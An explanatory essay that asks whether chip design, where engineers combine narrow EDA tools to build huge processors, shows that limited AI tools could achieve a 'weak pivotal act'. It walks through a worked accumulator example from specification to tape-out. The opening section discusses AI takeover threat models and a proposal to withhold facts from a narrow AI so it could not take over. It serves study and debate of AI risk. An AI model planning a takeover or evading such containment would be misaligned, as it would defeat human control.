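# Chip design as a precedent for people joining narrow tools into very complex designs

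## What is chip design supposed to show?

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic switches, called transistors, and the wires that connect them. The largest graphics processors (GPUs) of 2026 have hundreds of billions of transistors. NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU, a processor for AI work, has 336 billion. They are spread across two pieces of silicon in one package, each about as large as the factory's printing equipment allows. A person drawing one transistor per second without stopping would need more than ten thousand years to draw them all.

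Designers and specialised programs produce a chip of this size together, because the designers could not do it by hand and none of the programs could do it without them. The designers decide what the chip should do and how to divide the work among its large parts. The programs turn those decisions into circuits, place each component on the silicon, run the wires and check for mistakes. The designers then study the results, change the design or the settings, and run the programs again.

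This way of working may be a precedent for solving a problem in AI safety. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone, and that somebody will eventually build one. If people had only limited AI tools, each too weak to be dangerous, could they join those tools to build something that would remove the threat?

### Transistors, gates and design software

A transistor is a voltage-controlled switch. The voltage on its control terminal determines whether current can pass between its other two terminals. Transistors also produce voltages, so some can operate others. Engineers let a high voltage stand for 1 and a low voltage for 0.

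A logic gate is a small group of transistors whose output follows from its inputs by a fixed rule. The NAND gate, for example, gives 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. It is usually built from four transistors. Two sit in a row between the output and ground, and each conducts when its input is 1. The other two sit side by side between the output and the power supply, and each conducts when its input is 0. When both inputs are 1, the row conducts and pulls the output to 0. When either input is 0, the row stops conducting, at least one of the other two transistors conducts, and the output rises to 1.

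Engineers can build every other logical rule from NAND gates alone, and they build arithmetic from logical rules. When a circuit adds two binary digits, one rule gives the sum digit and another gives the carry. Gates connected in a loop can store a 0 or a 1. No single part of a processor is therefore hard to understand. The difficulty comes from the number of parts and their effects on one another. A signal that takes too long to cross the chip can spoil a calculation even if every gate is correct. Wires have to share limited space, and every transistor that switches gives off heat.

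Engineers cope with this through electronic design automation (EDA), which New Atlas describes as a category of software, hardware and services for specifying a chip, designing it, planning its assembly and verifying that it will work once manufactured. The precedent concerns the software. Each EDA program handles one step between specification and factory, such as translating code into gates or choosing routes for the wires, and a program that routes wires contains no information about what the chip is for.

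Such a program is a *narrow tool*, meaning it does one kind of task and sets no goals of its own. A narrow tool may still far outdo people at that task, as wire-routing software does. The *integrator* is whoever chooses the goals, runs the tools, and joins and judges their results. In chip design the integrator has been a team of engineers. Language models have begun to take on some of the design work, but people still direct it. "There is still a lot of human guidance," Karandikar, a computer architecture researcher at Berkeley, told Tom's Hardware (2026) about one such project, in which people supplied the ideas and the model worked out much of the finer detail.

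### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

Researchers who fear a lethal AI expect that within a few years of the first group's success, several others will be able to build the same thing, because knowledge spreads and hardware is plentiful. Some of those groups will take less care, so these researchers do not think one company can solve the problem by being careful. The *acute risk period* is the time during which anyone might build an AI that destroys the world, and a *pivotal act* is an action that ends that period. The examples in the literature are drastic, and include raising human intelligence far above its present range, running human minds as software at high speed, and directly preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence.

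The term "pivotal act" has a strict sense that people often loosen. The essay *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to applying it to anything that would delay advanced AI "for a few years or decades". It argues that a loose definition invites a bait and switch, in which someone stresses the enormous stakes of AI and then asks for support for a project whose effect on those stakes is doubtful. The distinction matters for the chip precedent too, because people with good tools might well build something that gave the world three more years. That would be worth having, but it would not end the acute risk period.

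A *weak pivotal act* is a pivotal act that an AI too limited to be dangerous could make possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, claims that none exists. He argues that an AI that is safe because it is weak changes little, since another group will build a stronger one some months later. Stopping every other group would take great power. People cannot do it without AI, so they would have to rely on a system that works out things they were not close to working out themselves, and weakness cannot make a system that capable safe. His usual illustration is burning every GPU in the world, which he does not recommend but offers as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take.

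The argument goes from "people cannot do this now" to "a powerful system must work it out for them", which leaves a gap. With several safe AIs, people might be able to do things that they cannot do now and that no safe AI could do alone. Yudkowsky would have to reply that none of these things is strong enough to be pivotal. He does say that the search for such an act has failed for good reason, because nothing guarantees that an act both weak and sufficient exists.

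### Who argues for human integration

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for people working with many specialised AI systems. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a model he called comprehensive AI services, in which people provide the goals and AI systems perform tasks, including the development of new services. These services could produce an agent that pursues goals across the world, but technical progress does not depend on having one. Drexler used engineering design as an example. He argued that high-level design divides into distinct subtasks that can be done without an agent, and that human oversight adds value to the work.

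He also warned that AI services could help someone develop dangerous agents and could empower bad actors. These risks limit how much the model can support the hope of a weak pivotal act. It describes a way to gain great capability without one all-purpose agent, but somebody with access to such services may build the agent anyway. In a later essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argued that design will be the bottleneck in manufacturing with atomic precision, and that AI will set its pace. He expected AI to expand people's ability to design and deploy complex systems of many kinds.

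Other people have tied the hope directly to the pivotal act. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo suggested that people could fill the gaps in what less general AIs can do. One forum reader, in a comment that appears alongside *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, thought that using an AI with a narrow task to "flip the board" was promising. The reader proposed withholding the facts about physics and human biology that the AI would need for a takeover, and using only solutions that people can verify or test. The second safeguard resembles what chip designers do, though the reader didn't name a task that would flip the board.

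Drexler has at least written about chips. *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes a passage in which he remarked that the complexity of a phone's processor is "beyond the full comprehension of any person alive", yet using the phone takes little skill. He predicted that the products of nanotechnology would hide their complexity from users in the same way. His point is about ease of use, and it doesn't address how engineers design something that none of them fully comprehends. Drexler, Ngo and the forum reader all argue for human integration in general. The argument from chips bases their hope on a particular engineering record, and they should not be held responsible for that argument.

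### The argument in four premises

With chips as the worked example, the case against Yudkowsky's claim runs as follows:

1. Chips are extremely complex designs.
2. People produce them by joining tools, none of which could do the whole.
3. What made this possible is present in other fields.
4. Something that can be built this way would suffice for a pivotal act.

If all four hold and the tools for the new task are also too limited to be dangerous, then a weak pivotal act exists.

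The transistor count is a poor measure of a chip's complexity, though complexity looks like the safest of these premises. NVIDIA's description of Rubin lists 224 streaming multiprocessors and 896 Tensor Cores, which are units for matrix arithmetic. These are copies of a few designs, so an engineer who has finished one multiprocessor can reuse its design for the next. A better measure is the number of distinct decisions that interact, which is far smaller than Rubin's 336 billion transistors. How impressive the precedent is depends on that number.

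The history of the industry can settle whether people joined narrow tools into very complex designs, but it is harder to tell how much of the ability lies in the tools and how much in the people. If the software does most of the inventing and people mainly choose among its outputs, a stronger set of tools might take people a long way in a new field. If instead the engineers supply the ideas and the software saves them labour, the precedent is mostly evidence about skilled people, who are scarce and slow to train, and the tools would speed up only what those people already know how to do. Speed also matters for safety. Yudkowsky expects the first group to have somewhere between a few months and two years before others catch up, so an arrangement that needs decades to mature may arrive too late even if it works.

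Applying the chip precedent to other fields requires a definite account of what made chip design possible. Candidates include parts that behave predictably, specifications exact enough for a program to check, and the chance to find most errors in simulation before anyone pays for manufacture. Anyone whose argument rests on such features has to show that they are also present in the field where the pivotal thing lies, but not in every field. Success in designing better batteries, for example, would extend the precedent without helping the safety argument.

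The last premise is the most open to doubt, because the other three could be true while it is false. Supporting it requires naming something that people could build with narrow tools and that would end the acute risk period in the strict sense. Designing a chip also differs in kind from carrying out a pivotal act, which has to succeed against other groups, many of whom would resist it. Silicon does not change in response to a design, but opponents can, so a design that passes every laboratory test may still fail once they respond to it.

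One way to ease the burden is to give up the idea of a single act. The essay *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate steps. According to the essay, this requires more coordination but may be more practical and involve less extreme risks. In one respect, chip design is more like this approach than like a single act, because many people each handle part of the work. But rival AI developers have no equivalent of the employer who can settle disagreements among a chip project's engineers.

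## How does a chip get from a specification to a factory?

An 8-bit accumulator is a small circuit that keeps a running total. On each tick of a clock, it adds an 8-bit number (0 to 255) to the total. A reset signal sets the total back to zero. Grad and Stine take such a block from code to a finished layout in *Standard Cell Based Design using Cadence PKS, Cadence Silicon Ensemble, Synopsys PrimeTime*, a tutorial from the Illinois Institute of Technology. Wang and Oruklu (2013), at the same institute, repeat the exercise with newer tools in *ECE429 Lab9* and end up with 30 cells. Engineers put the parts of a large processor through the same stages.

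### From specification to code

The specification states what the block must do and how fast. For the accumulator, it could be one sentence: add the input to the total on every tick, clear the total on reset, and run at 100 MHz, or one tick every 10 nanoseconds (ns). That sentence leaves out what should happen when the total goes above 255, the largest number eight bits can hold. The block could go back to 0, stay at 255 or send a warning signal. The right choice depends on what the rest of the chip does with the total.

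The architecture divides the work among parts and sets how much each part does per tick. An eight-bit adder finishes the sum in one tick, while a one-bit adder, adding one digit at a time, takes eight ticks but less space. For a whole system, designers have a much wider choice, including an ordinary processor running a program, an FPGA (a chip that its buyer can reconfigure after manufacture) or a dedicated chip. Lecture notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) call these first steps "extremely hard" and say they require a lot of design experience, because designers can usually make any of the options work.

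Designers then describe the block in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which says what moves between storage elements on each clock tick. In Verilog, a common language for RTL, the heart of the accumulator is three lines:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset) acc <= 0;
  else       acc <= acc + in;
```

Here `clk` is the clock, `acc` the total and `in` the input. Each time the clock signal rises, the total becomes 0 if reset is on, and otherwise the old total plus the input. The code doesn't specify gates or a method of addition, but it does determine what happens on overflow, perhaps without anyone having thought about it. Because `acc` has eight bits, the sum loses its ninth bit, and 255 plus 1 gives 0.

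According to the comment at the top of Grad and Stine's file, the total clears when reset is 0, which is the opposite of what the code does. Synthesis programs ignore comments, so none of the tools reports the contradiction. An engineer who trusted the comment when connecting the block would hold the total at zero when it was supposed to count.

Verification means checking that the design does what its specification says, and it starts with simulation. Engineers write a testbench, which is code that feeds inputs to the design and records what comes out. Grad and Stine's testbench holds the input at 1 and runs for 50 ns, while the total climbs from 0 to 4. This shows that the accumulator can count, but the upper five bits of the total never change. The accumulator has 65,536 combinations of total and input, few enough for a computer to try them all. A processor has far too many, so engineers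 need other methods.

### From code to gates

Logic synthesis automatically translates RTL into a netlist, a list of gates or cells and the wires that join them. The cells come from a library of standard cells, which are small, reusable layouts of one gate or storage element. Specialists design each cell once and record its function, size and speed. *ECE 5745 Tutorial 5* (Batten, 2021) describes a three-input NAND cell from an open library. The cell takes up 1.064 square micrometres, and a table gives its delay under different conditions, such as 16 picoseconds (ps) for a quickly changing input and a light load.

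A netlist for the lowest bit of the accumulator could look like this, in the cell names of that library:

```verilog
XNOR2_X1 u1        (.A(acc[0]), .B(in[0]), .ZN(n1));
NOR2_X1  u2        (.A1(reset), .A2(n1),   .ZN(n2));
DFF_X1   acc_reg_0 (.D(n2),     .CK(clk),  .Q(acc[0]));
```

Each line places one cell and names the wires on its pins. The first cell outputs 0 when the old bit and the input bit differ. The second outputs 1 only when reset is off and the first cell's output is 0. The third is a flip-flop, a storage element that copies its input to its output when the clock ticks. When reset is off, the new bit is therefore 1 only if the old bit and the input bit differ, which is the rule for adding two binary digits. The other seven bits need more gates because each also receives a carry from the bit below.

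In synthesis, people set the target and a program picks the gates. The front-end half of Cornell's *ECE 6745 Tutorial 6* explains that the designer specifies a cycle time and the program tries to meet it with as little area and power as it can, rather than looking for the fastest possible circuit. Depending on the target, it may build a small, slow adder that passes the carry from digit to digit, or one that uses extra gates to work out carries in advance.

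Next, a program checks timing by adding up the delays along every path from one storage element to the next. The slowest path, called the critical path, limits the clock speed. In Grad and Stine's circuit it runs from the lowest input bit to the top bit of the total, as expected when a carry can travel through the whole sum. The signal takes 3.09 ns to travel this path and has 9.69 ns available, slightly less than a full clock cycle, mainly because a flip-flop needs its input to settle before the clock rises. The difference of 6.60 ns is the slack, which would be negative if the circuit were too slow.

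With so much slack, the engineer could set a higher target clock speed. Grad and Stine point out that raising it from 100 to 350 MHz would force the program to bring the path's delay below 2.86 ns. Given an impossible target such as 3,000 MHz, the program would run for a long time and produce the fastest circuit it could find, with many extra gates.

Engineers then run the original testbench on the netlist to see whether it still counts. They also have to read the synthesis program's warnings. According to Cornell, the program usually keeps going after warning about seriously faulty RTL, and the resulting netlist may be completely wrong.

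### From gates to a layout

Everything up to the netlist belongs to the *front end*, and the layout work that follows is the *back end*. Layout begins with floorplanning, or deciding where the chip's large blocks go. Many of these are macros, ready-made blocks, usually memories, that designers place as one piece. The accumulator has no macros, so its floorplan is only an outline, a density (the share of the space that cells fill) and the grid of wires that brings power to the cells. The back-end half of Cornell's *ECE 6745 Tutorial 6* uses a square with a density of 70%. If the density is too high, the layout program runs for a very long time and eventually stops without a result. At 70%, Wang and Oruklu's 30 cells, which cover 158.6 square micrometres, would need a square about 15 micrometres on a side.

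Placement and routing give every cell a position and every connection a path. In the Cornell tutorial, the engineer starts placement with one command, and the program sets the cells in rows with connected cells close together. The cells in Grad and Stine's accumulator sit in five rows, with gaps near the centre to leave space for the wires, which are most numerous there.

Clock distribution comes between placement and routing. The accumulator's clock signal has to reach its eight flip-flops at nearly the same moment, so a program builds a branching tree of wires and buffers, which are gates that pass a signal on unchanged. The circuit also fails, at any clock speed, if new data reaches a flip-flop before the flip-flop has finished storing the old data. In Cornell's example, a block that sorts four numbers, one input had almost no logic in its way, so the program, without being asked by an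 engineer, put four buffers in a row on it to delay the signal by about 80 ps.

Routing happens in two passes. The first assigns each wire a rough path across the chip, and the second fixes the exact metal layer and position of every segment. Before routing, the delays are estimates because the wire lengths aren't known. When Grad and Stine recalculated the timing with the real wires, the slack fell only from 6.60 to 6.57 ns because the block is tiny. On a large chip, the wires can add much more delay.

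### Sign-off, tape-out and the first chips

Sign-off is the final set of checks a layout must pass before manufacture. One program recalculates the timing, another looks for shapes the factory cannot print reliably, such as wires too close together, and a third compares the layout's transistors and wires with the netlist. Engineers also compare the final netlist with the original RTL, because programs have altered the circuit several times since anyone simulated it. Wang and Oruklu warn that simulation cannot be guaranteed to find every error, and use a program to prove mathematically that the two descriptions behave alike.

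Tape-out is sending the finished design to the factory, usually as a file in the GDSII format, which lists the shapes on each layer of the chip. Wang and Oruklu's router produced a GDSII file with only wires and cell positions, so they had to add each cell's inner layout from the library to complete it.

The factory then makes many copies. Test machines feed each copy inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, which catches manufacturing faults in individual copies. Engineers also run some of the copies that pass at different speeds, voltages and temperatures to look for design errors, which all copies share. If they find a serious error that software cannot work around, the company has to pay for a respin, a second manufacturing run to correct it.

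| Stage | What people decide | What the tools produce | What check follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Function, speed, limits on size and power, odd cases such as overflow | Little, perhaps rough estimates | Review with the people who will use the block |
| Architecture | Division into blocks, work done per tick | Performance simulations | Comparison with the specification |
| RTL | What each block does on every tick | Warnings about suspicious code | Code review |
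| Verification | What to test and what counts as correct | Simulated outputs | Comparison with expected outputs |
| Logic synthesis | Target clock speed, cell library | Netlist | Timing estimate, simulation of the netlist |
| Floorplanning | Outline, density, often the position of macros | Rows for cells, power grid | Room for cells and wires, power supply |
| Placement | General settings | A position for every cell | Crowding and timing estimates |
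| Clock distribution | Limits on differences in arrival time | Tree of wires and buffers | Signals neither too late nor too early |
| Routing | Layers available, general settings | A path for every wire | Spacing, breaks and short circuits |
| Sign-off | Operating conditions, response to any failure | Reports on timing, shapes and matching | All reports clean |
| Tape-out | Whether to spend the money | Layout file | The factory's own checks |
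| First chips | What to measure, whether to pay for a respin | Test inputs and measurements | Comparison with the specification |

### How engineers steer the tools

Engineers direct most of this work through text files. A constraint file sets conditions that the circuit must meet. For a 100 MHz accumulator it could begin:

```tcl
create_clock -name clk -period 10 [get_ports clk]
set_input_delay  1 -clock clk [get_ports in]
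set_output_delay 1 -clock clk [get_ports acc]
```

The clock ticks every 10 ns, the input may arrive up to 1 ns after a tick, and the total must be ready 1 ns before the next tick. The synthesis and layout programs both use these numbers, so an error in them affects both. The constraint file in WPI's *Design Flow* defaults to a clock period of 20 ns. An engineer who wanted 100 MHz but forgot to change the default would get a timing report with no violations for a circuit that only had to reach 50 MHz.

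A script lists the operations a tool should carry out, in order. Debian's *counter.ys*, a short script for the open-source synthesis program Yosys, reads the RTL of a counter and simplifies it, matches the storage elements and then the remaining logic to cells in a library, and writes out the netlist. Engineers rarely write a script from scratch. Grad and Stine's students change four values in a prepared script for synthesis (the source file, the name of the block, the clock pin and the target frequency) and two in the script for layout.

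WPI's lecture shows how much such a file can automate for a small block, a multiplier joined to an accumulator. The file names the code and the clock, sets the clock period at 15 ns and sets a target of filling 40% of the area with cells. OpenLane, a free package of design tools, then ran 72 steps on its own. Nineteen of them have "checker" in their names, and six recalculate timing as the layout takes shape. The run did not include simulation, which engineers have to do separately, so if the RTL had subtracted instead of adding, OpenLane could have finished all 72 steps and produced a clean layout of the wrong circuit.

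### What happens when a stage fails

*OpenLayout* (2026), a paper on an open platform for chip layout, describes the physical stages as strongly coupled. The floorplan limits what placement can do, and placement determines how much time and space remain for the clock tree and the wires. A problem that appears in routing may therefore originate several stages earlier.

Suppose the accumulator must run at 350 MHz, which allows its critical path 2.86 ns, but after routing the path takes 2.95 ns. The engineers can rerun the layout program with stronger cells on that path, or change the floorplan to shorten the wires. They can also repeat synthesis with a stricter target so that the netlist has time to spare, or accept a slower clock, as Cornell tells students to do when a design misses its timing after layout.

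If none of this is acceptable, they can change the RTL. The carry has to pass through eight bits in one tick, and the designer can split the journey in two:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  {carry, low} <= low + in[3:0];
  in_high      <= in[7:4];
  high         <= high + in_high + carry;
end
```

(The reset is left out here.) The first tick adds the lower four bits and stores the carry. The second adds the upper four bits and that carry. Each addition covers half as many bits, so the clock can run faster, but the upper half of the total now arrives one tick after the lower half. Fixing a 0.09 ns miss in routing has therefore changed the architecture, because any block that reads the total has to allow for the delay, and the old testbench will report errors until someone rewrites it.

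Reopening an early stage gives engineers more freedom but discards more finished work. Grad and Stine estimate that one round can take days or weeks on a large design. If one path is slightly too slow, a late repair is probably enough, but hundreds of slow paths leaving the same block suggest a fault in the RTL or the architecture. Someone has to read the reports and decide which is the case. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025), which compares free and commercial tools on chips for particle physics, counts each full repeat of placement and routing after an engineer has edited the constraints, scripts or floorplan as one "manual iteration". Rewriting the RTL would be extra work that this count leaves out.

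Restarting a stage is simple in itself. OpenROAD, the open-source layout software that OpenLane extends, has a command that deletes the results of any one stage so that engineers can run it again. Companies want AI agents to do more of the repeated work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* describes a planned model that would run the tools and revise the design before an engineer reviews it.

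### Where people use their judgement

An engineer can detect when two parts of a chip are competing for the same resource, but a program working on only one of them cannot. Cornell's sorting block has a clock period of 700 ps. The constraints reserve 50 ps for whatever follows the block, and its slowest path takes 607 of the remaining 650. If the next block needed 100 ps, the sorting block would miss its limit by 7 ps. The layout program treats the 50 ps as fixed, so the engineers responsible for the two blocks would have to decide which one gets less time, or whether to move some of the work from one to the other. They make similar trades in area and power.

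Below that level people mostly act through general settings. *Insights from Basilisk* (2024) describes the design of a chip with several million gates, in which wires crowded together in dense regions. OpenROAD's placement program accepted settings only for the whole chip. The engineers adjusted these and the physical constraints, but found it difficult to lower the density in one region without affecting the placement everywhere else.

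People give almost no attention to the position of any single ordinary cell. WPI's 72-step example has one step for placing macros manually and another for customizing the positions of the block's pins, but none for placing ordinary cells by hand. WPI calls the back end the more intricate half of the process, even though the RTL, the main thing people supply, enters at the front.

OpenROAD aims to remove people from that half, with a "No-Human-In-Loop" path from RTL to finished layout within 24 hours. The project reports over 600 tape-outs through manufacturing programmes on 130 nm and 180 nm processes, which are decades old and much easier to design for than the processes used for the newest processors. Engineers can still step in at any stage. Even when they don't, the automation starts from RTL, after people have chosen what the chip is for, divided it into blocks and decided what each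 block does on every clock tick.

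## How can people direct the design of billions of transistors?

OpenROAD's automated path starts from RTL, which people write line by line. A 1,024-core processor described later in this section has about 75,000 transistors for every line its designers wrote. Engineers can work at that ratio because of abstraction and repetition. Abstraction lets them ignore most of the detail below the level they are working on, and repetition lets them use one finished design thousands or millions of times.

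### What engineers can ignore

Someone who writes `acc + in` doesn't have to think about voltages, wire widths or the light that prints patterns on silicon, because they can rely on a few simple statements: a wire carries 0 or 1, a cell has a known delay, and the factory can make any layout that obeys its rules. None of these is exactly true, but engineers have arranged the physical details so that small deviations from them rarely matter.

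*Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2005) gives the example of a 5-volt circuit in which 0 to 0.5 volts counts as 0 and 4.5 to 5 volts counts as 1. Suppose stray effects disturb each gate's output by up to 0.1 volts and a signal passes through 100 gates in a row. If every gate copied its input voltage, as an analog amplifier does, the errors could add up to 10 volts, twice the circuit's range.

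A logic gate produces a new output voltage instead of copying its input. In the NAND gate, a transistor that should be off stays off at 0.3 volts, because it needs a higher voltage to conduct. The gate therefore connects its output to the power supply, as it would if the input were exactly 0. The output is 5 volts, off by at most 0.1, and the error stays within that limit after 100 gates. But if a disturbance is big enough to push a voltage across the range, the next gate may pass on the wrong bit.

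The clock lets a circuit tolerate variation in timing, as the threshold lets it tolerate variation in voltage. A flip-flop copies its input only at the clock tick, so the accumulator would give the same total whether its slowest path took 1 ns or 9 ns. Engineers only need to know that a signal arrives within its limits, so a table of cell delays with some margin is enough.

The factory's *design rules* limit the shapes in a layout. For example, a rule sets the smallest width of a wire, or the smallest gap between two wires, so that a slightly misplaced edge doesn't break a wire or join it to its neighbour. The textbook *Digital Integrated Circuit Design from VLSI Architectures to CMOS Fabrication* lists the reasons for such limits, including the diffraction of light and the misalignment of the photomasks, the stencils for each layer.

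### How the layers came about

In the mid-1970s these rules were complicated. *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (Conway, 2012) reports that each new manufacturing process had its own rule book, often 40 pages long, and that layout designers used odd angles and curves to save space. People outside the semiconductor firms could rarely get a chip made. Conway compares this to a world in which only writers employed by printing plants could publish.

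Conway was a computer architect at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she worked with Carver Mead, a specialist in device physics at Caltech. In 1977 she looked for the simplest set of rules that would still work. She halved the largest of a process's minimum widths, gaps and overlaps, called the result lambda (λ), and expressed the rules as multiples of it. For example, the strip that forms a transistor's control terminal had to be at least 2λ wide, and a metal wire at least 3λ. The rules filled two pages.

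Because the rules are ratios, a designer can reuse a layout in a finer process by changing the value of λ. UC Davis course slides by Baas give λ as 0.25 micrometres for a 0.5-micrometre process and 0.09 for a 0.18-micrometre process. A strip 2λ wide is therefore 0.5 micrometres in the older process and 0.18 in the newer one.

Using one number for every limit wastes space on the chip. Conway accepted the waste because the number of transistors that fit on a chip was doubling about every two years, and she thought a team would gain more by moving quickly to the next process than by making a layout more compact for the current one. The rules also let designers and factories work separately. A designer needed two pages of rules and a value for λ, and the factory did not need to know what the chip was for.

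This worked best for digital circuits. Lyon, a colleague of Conway's at Xerox, wrote in his guide to simplified layout rules that analog circuits needed stricter rules and more statistics about the manufacturing process, which often required a cooperative factory. He advised independent digital designers to avoid needing that much detail, which they could do because digital gates tolerate small voltage errors.

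Mead and Conway set out the method in a textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), after Conway tried it on a class of 32 students at MIT in 1978. Cadence, which sells EDA software, says in a blog post that chip design belonged to specialists until 1979 and credits the book with changing that. Tech Design Forum's *DATE* calls the book a key blueprint, but notes that some of its core assumptions were wrong and that other ideas won out over the "silicon compiler", a program that would turn a high-level description directly into a layout.

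Layouts that remain usable after a manufacturing process changes are worth keeping in a shared library, and standard cells let designers reuse gates in the same way. Whitney says that until about 1980 designers often shaped each device to fit the space available. That saved area but mixed device design with system design, which he thought would make it impossible to design anything complex quickly.

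Designers still had to choose the cells and connect them. In the 1980s, hardware description languages such as Verilog let them describe a circuit's behaviour as text, mainly for simulation. Late in the decade, commercial logic synthesis tools began turning the same text into a netlist. Engineers could then write RTL without choosing gates, and the front end and the back end became separate jobs.

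The division between designers and factories became a division between companies. A *foundry* is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. According to Routledge's description of a manual it publishes on design rules, foundries make more than half of all integrated circuits. NVIDIA, for example, designs processors and pays foundries to make them.

### Why it helps to divide a design

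Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem-solving, explained the advantage of such divisions before the modern chip industry existed. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in a few hours, but takes days to even out between rooms. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperature will change.

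Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Elements within each part interact strongly, but the parts interact weakly with one another, and in the long run each part depends only on the aggregate behaviour of the others. Similarly, a well-designed block on a chip may contain a million internal signals, but its neighbours depend only on the signals at its edge and when they arrive.

Simon also showed how much effort separate checks can save. His example was a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who can test only complete combinations needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs about 500. Engineers get similar feedback when they can test an adder before the rest of the processor exists. The comparison overstates the benefit for chip design, because the adder's correct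 design may change later, as when a routing problem forces a change to the RTL.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark developed these ideas into an economic theory in their book *Design Rules* (2000). They borrowed the term "design rules" from Mead and Conway and apply it to any constraint that designers of separate parts must obey so that the parts will work together. Baldwin said on the podcast The Innovation Show that such rules let people who had no role in the original design make things compatible with it. A foundry's customers are in this position.

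*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* distinguishes hidden modules, whose design decisions don't affect other modules, from visible modules, which contain the rules that other modules must follow. Designers can try several versions of a hidden module and keep the best without disturbing the rest of the design. In the accumulator, replacing a slow adder with a fast one is a hidden change, but splitting the addition across two ticks is not, because other blocks rely on a rule about when the total is ready.

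The theory does not specify where to put the boundaries. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* tests this choice in a simulation. Designers settled early on inferior designs when there were too few divisions, and did worse when there were too many, cycling through designs without improving them. Chip engineers choose the main boundaries when they set the architecture, before running any layout tools.

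### Where the layers leak

A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so a plain wire twice as long takes about four times as long to carry a signal. This mattered little when gates were slow. As gates shrank and sped up, wires caused a larger share of the delay, and a synthesis program that ignored positions could no longer identify the fastest netlist. EDA companies responded by joining synthesis, placement and routing, which had been separate programs, into flows that revise the gates and their positions together.

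Two wires side by side also interfere with each other, which is called *crosstalk*. When one changes voltage, it disturbs the voltage of the other, and if the second is changing in the opposite direction, its signal arrives late. The factory's spacing rule keeps the wires from touching but does not prevent crosstalk.

Heat is harder to confine to a block, because two blocks that are each cool enough alone may overheat the chip together. Whitney argued that chips are easy to divide into blocks because they process signals, which takes little power. In 2005 he added that processors' power use was reaching "astounding levels" and that there were some signs of *integrality*, meaning that designers cannot treat the parts separately.

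Transistors with the same layout do not behave identically because manufacturing varies. Engineers therefore check a design at slow and fast extremes and leave a margin, which makes most chips slower than they could be. The λ rules do not scale perfectly either, because bonding pads, where the factory attaches outside wires, do not shrink in proportion to the transistors. *CMOS Design Rules* explains that companies therefore often keep one set of rules in λ and another in micrometres.

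After interviewing people at 60 companies and 15 research institutions involved in chip design, Ernst (2004) argued in *Limits to Modularity* that finer manufacturing processes and putting whole systems on one chip had made it impossible to specify the parts unambiguously. That threatened the basis on which separate firms shared the work. But the split between design firms and foundries has survived, so these problems seem to have made cooperation more laborious without ending it.

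Dividing a design into layers lets people work without understanding the whole, but it can also lead them to miss improvements that require understanding several layers at once. At IBM in the mid-1960s, Conway recalls, the architects, logic designers, circuit designers and packaging engineers each improved their own level and passed the result to the next group. The architects were looking for a way to start several instructions per clock tick. Conway found one that people who knew only one level had missed, by combining a change in the architecture with a trick in the circuits. She says it more than doubled the performance of the planned machine, although IBM never built the machine.

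### How much of a chip is copies?

*Epiphany-V* (Olofsson, 2016) describes a processor with 4.56 billion transistors in enough detail to estimate how many of them required separate design. The chip has 1,024 identical cores, each a complete small processor, and 64 MB of memory spread evenly among them.

A memory cell of the usual kind stores one bit in six transistors. Four form the loop that holds the bit, and two connect it to the wires for reading and writing. At that rate, 64 MB needs about 3.2 billion transistors, or 71% of the chip. They are all copies of a few tiny layouts. In Verilog, one line can describe the 64 KB that belongs to one core:

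```verilog
reg [63:0] mem [0:8191];
```

The line specifies 8,192 words of 64 bits each. Designers normally use ready-made memory macros instead of having a synthesis program build such a block from flip-flops, but they still decide little more than its size and how to access it. Simon would have called the memory a very flat hierarchy, like a diamond, which has an enormous number of atoms but little structure above them.

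That leaves about 1.3 billion transistors, or 1.3 million per core. The per-core figure is slightly too high because it includes the circuits around the chip's edge that communicate with other chips. Those are also mostly copies, 32 on each side. The whole chip has about 3,500 times as many transistors as the non-memory part of one core.

Olofsson compares Epiphany-V with other processors, including a 24-core Intel Broadwell chip. The same estimate for that chip gives a very different answer:

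| | Epiphany-V | Intel Broadwell |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 4.56 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Memory on the chip | 64 MB | about 68 MB |
| Share of transistors in memory cells | about 71% | about 48% |
| Cores | 1,024 | 24 |
| Other transistors per core | about 1.3 million | about 160 million |
| All transistors, divided by the row above | about 3,500 | about 45 |

The Broadwell figure of 160 million overstates the amount of distinct design because it includes circuits that the cores share and parts repeated within each core. The comparison still shows that Epiphany-V is an unusually regular chip. Dividing the transistor count of NVIDIA's Rubin by its 224 streaming multiprocessors gives 1.5 billion each, but that figure includes memory and four Tensor Cores per multiprocessor, so it is a poor measure of distinct design.

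Olofsson's team wrote 61,000 lines of RTL for Epiphany-V, 9,000 lines of scripts for the layout tools, and 9,000 lines of verification code. Olofsson did most of the work himself. About 95% of the RTL was new, although the design was the fifth generation of its architecture and the team knew what had worked before.

Computing time also followed the number of distinct blocks more closely than the number of transistors. Synthesis took a little over an hour for all the blocks. The chip as a whole needed no synthesis of its own, because the finished tiles fit together edge to edge with no further logic between them. Checking the complete layout against the factory's rules took 11 hours, longer than any other whole-chip step.

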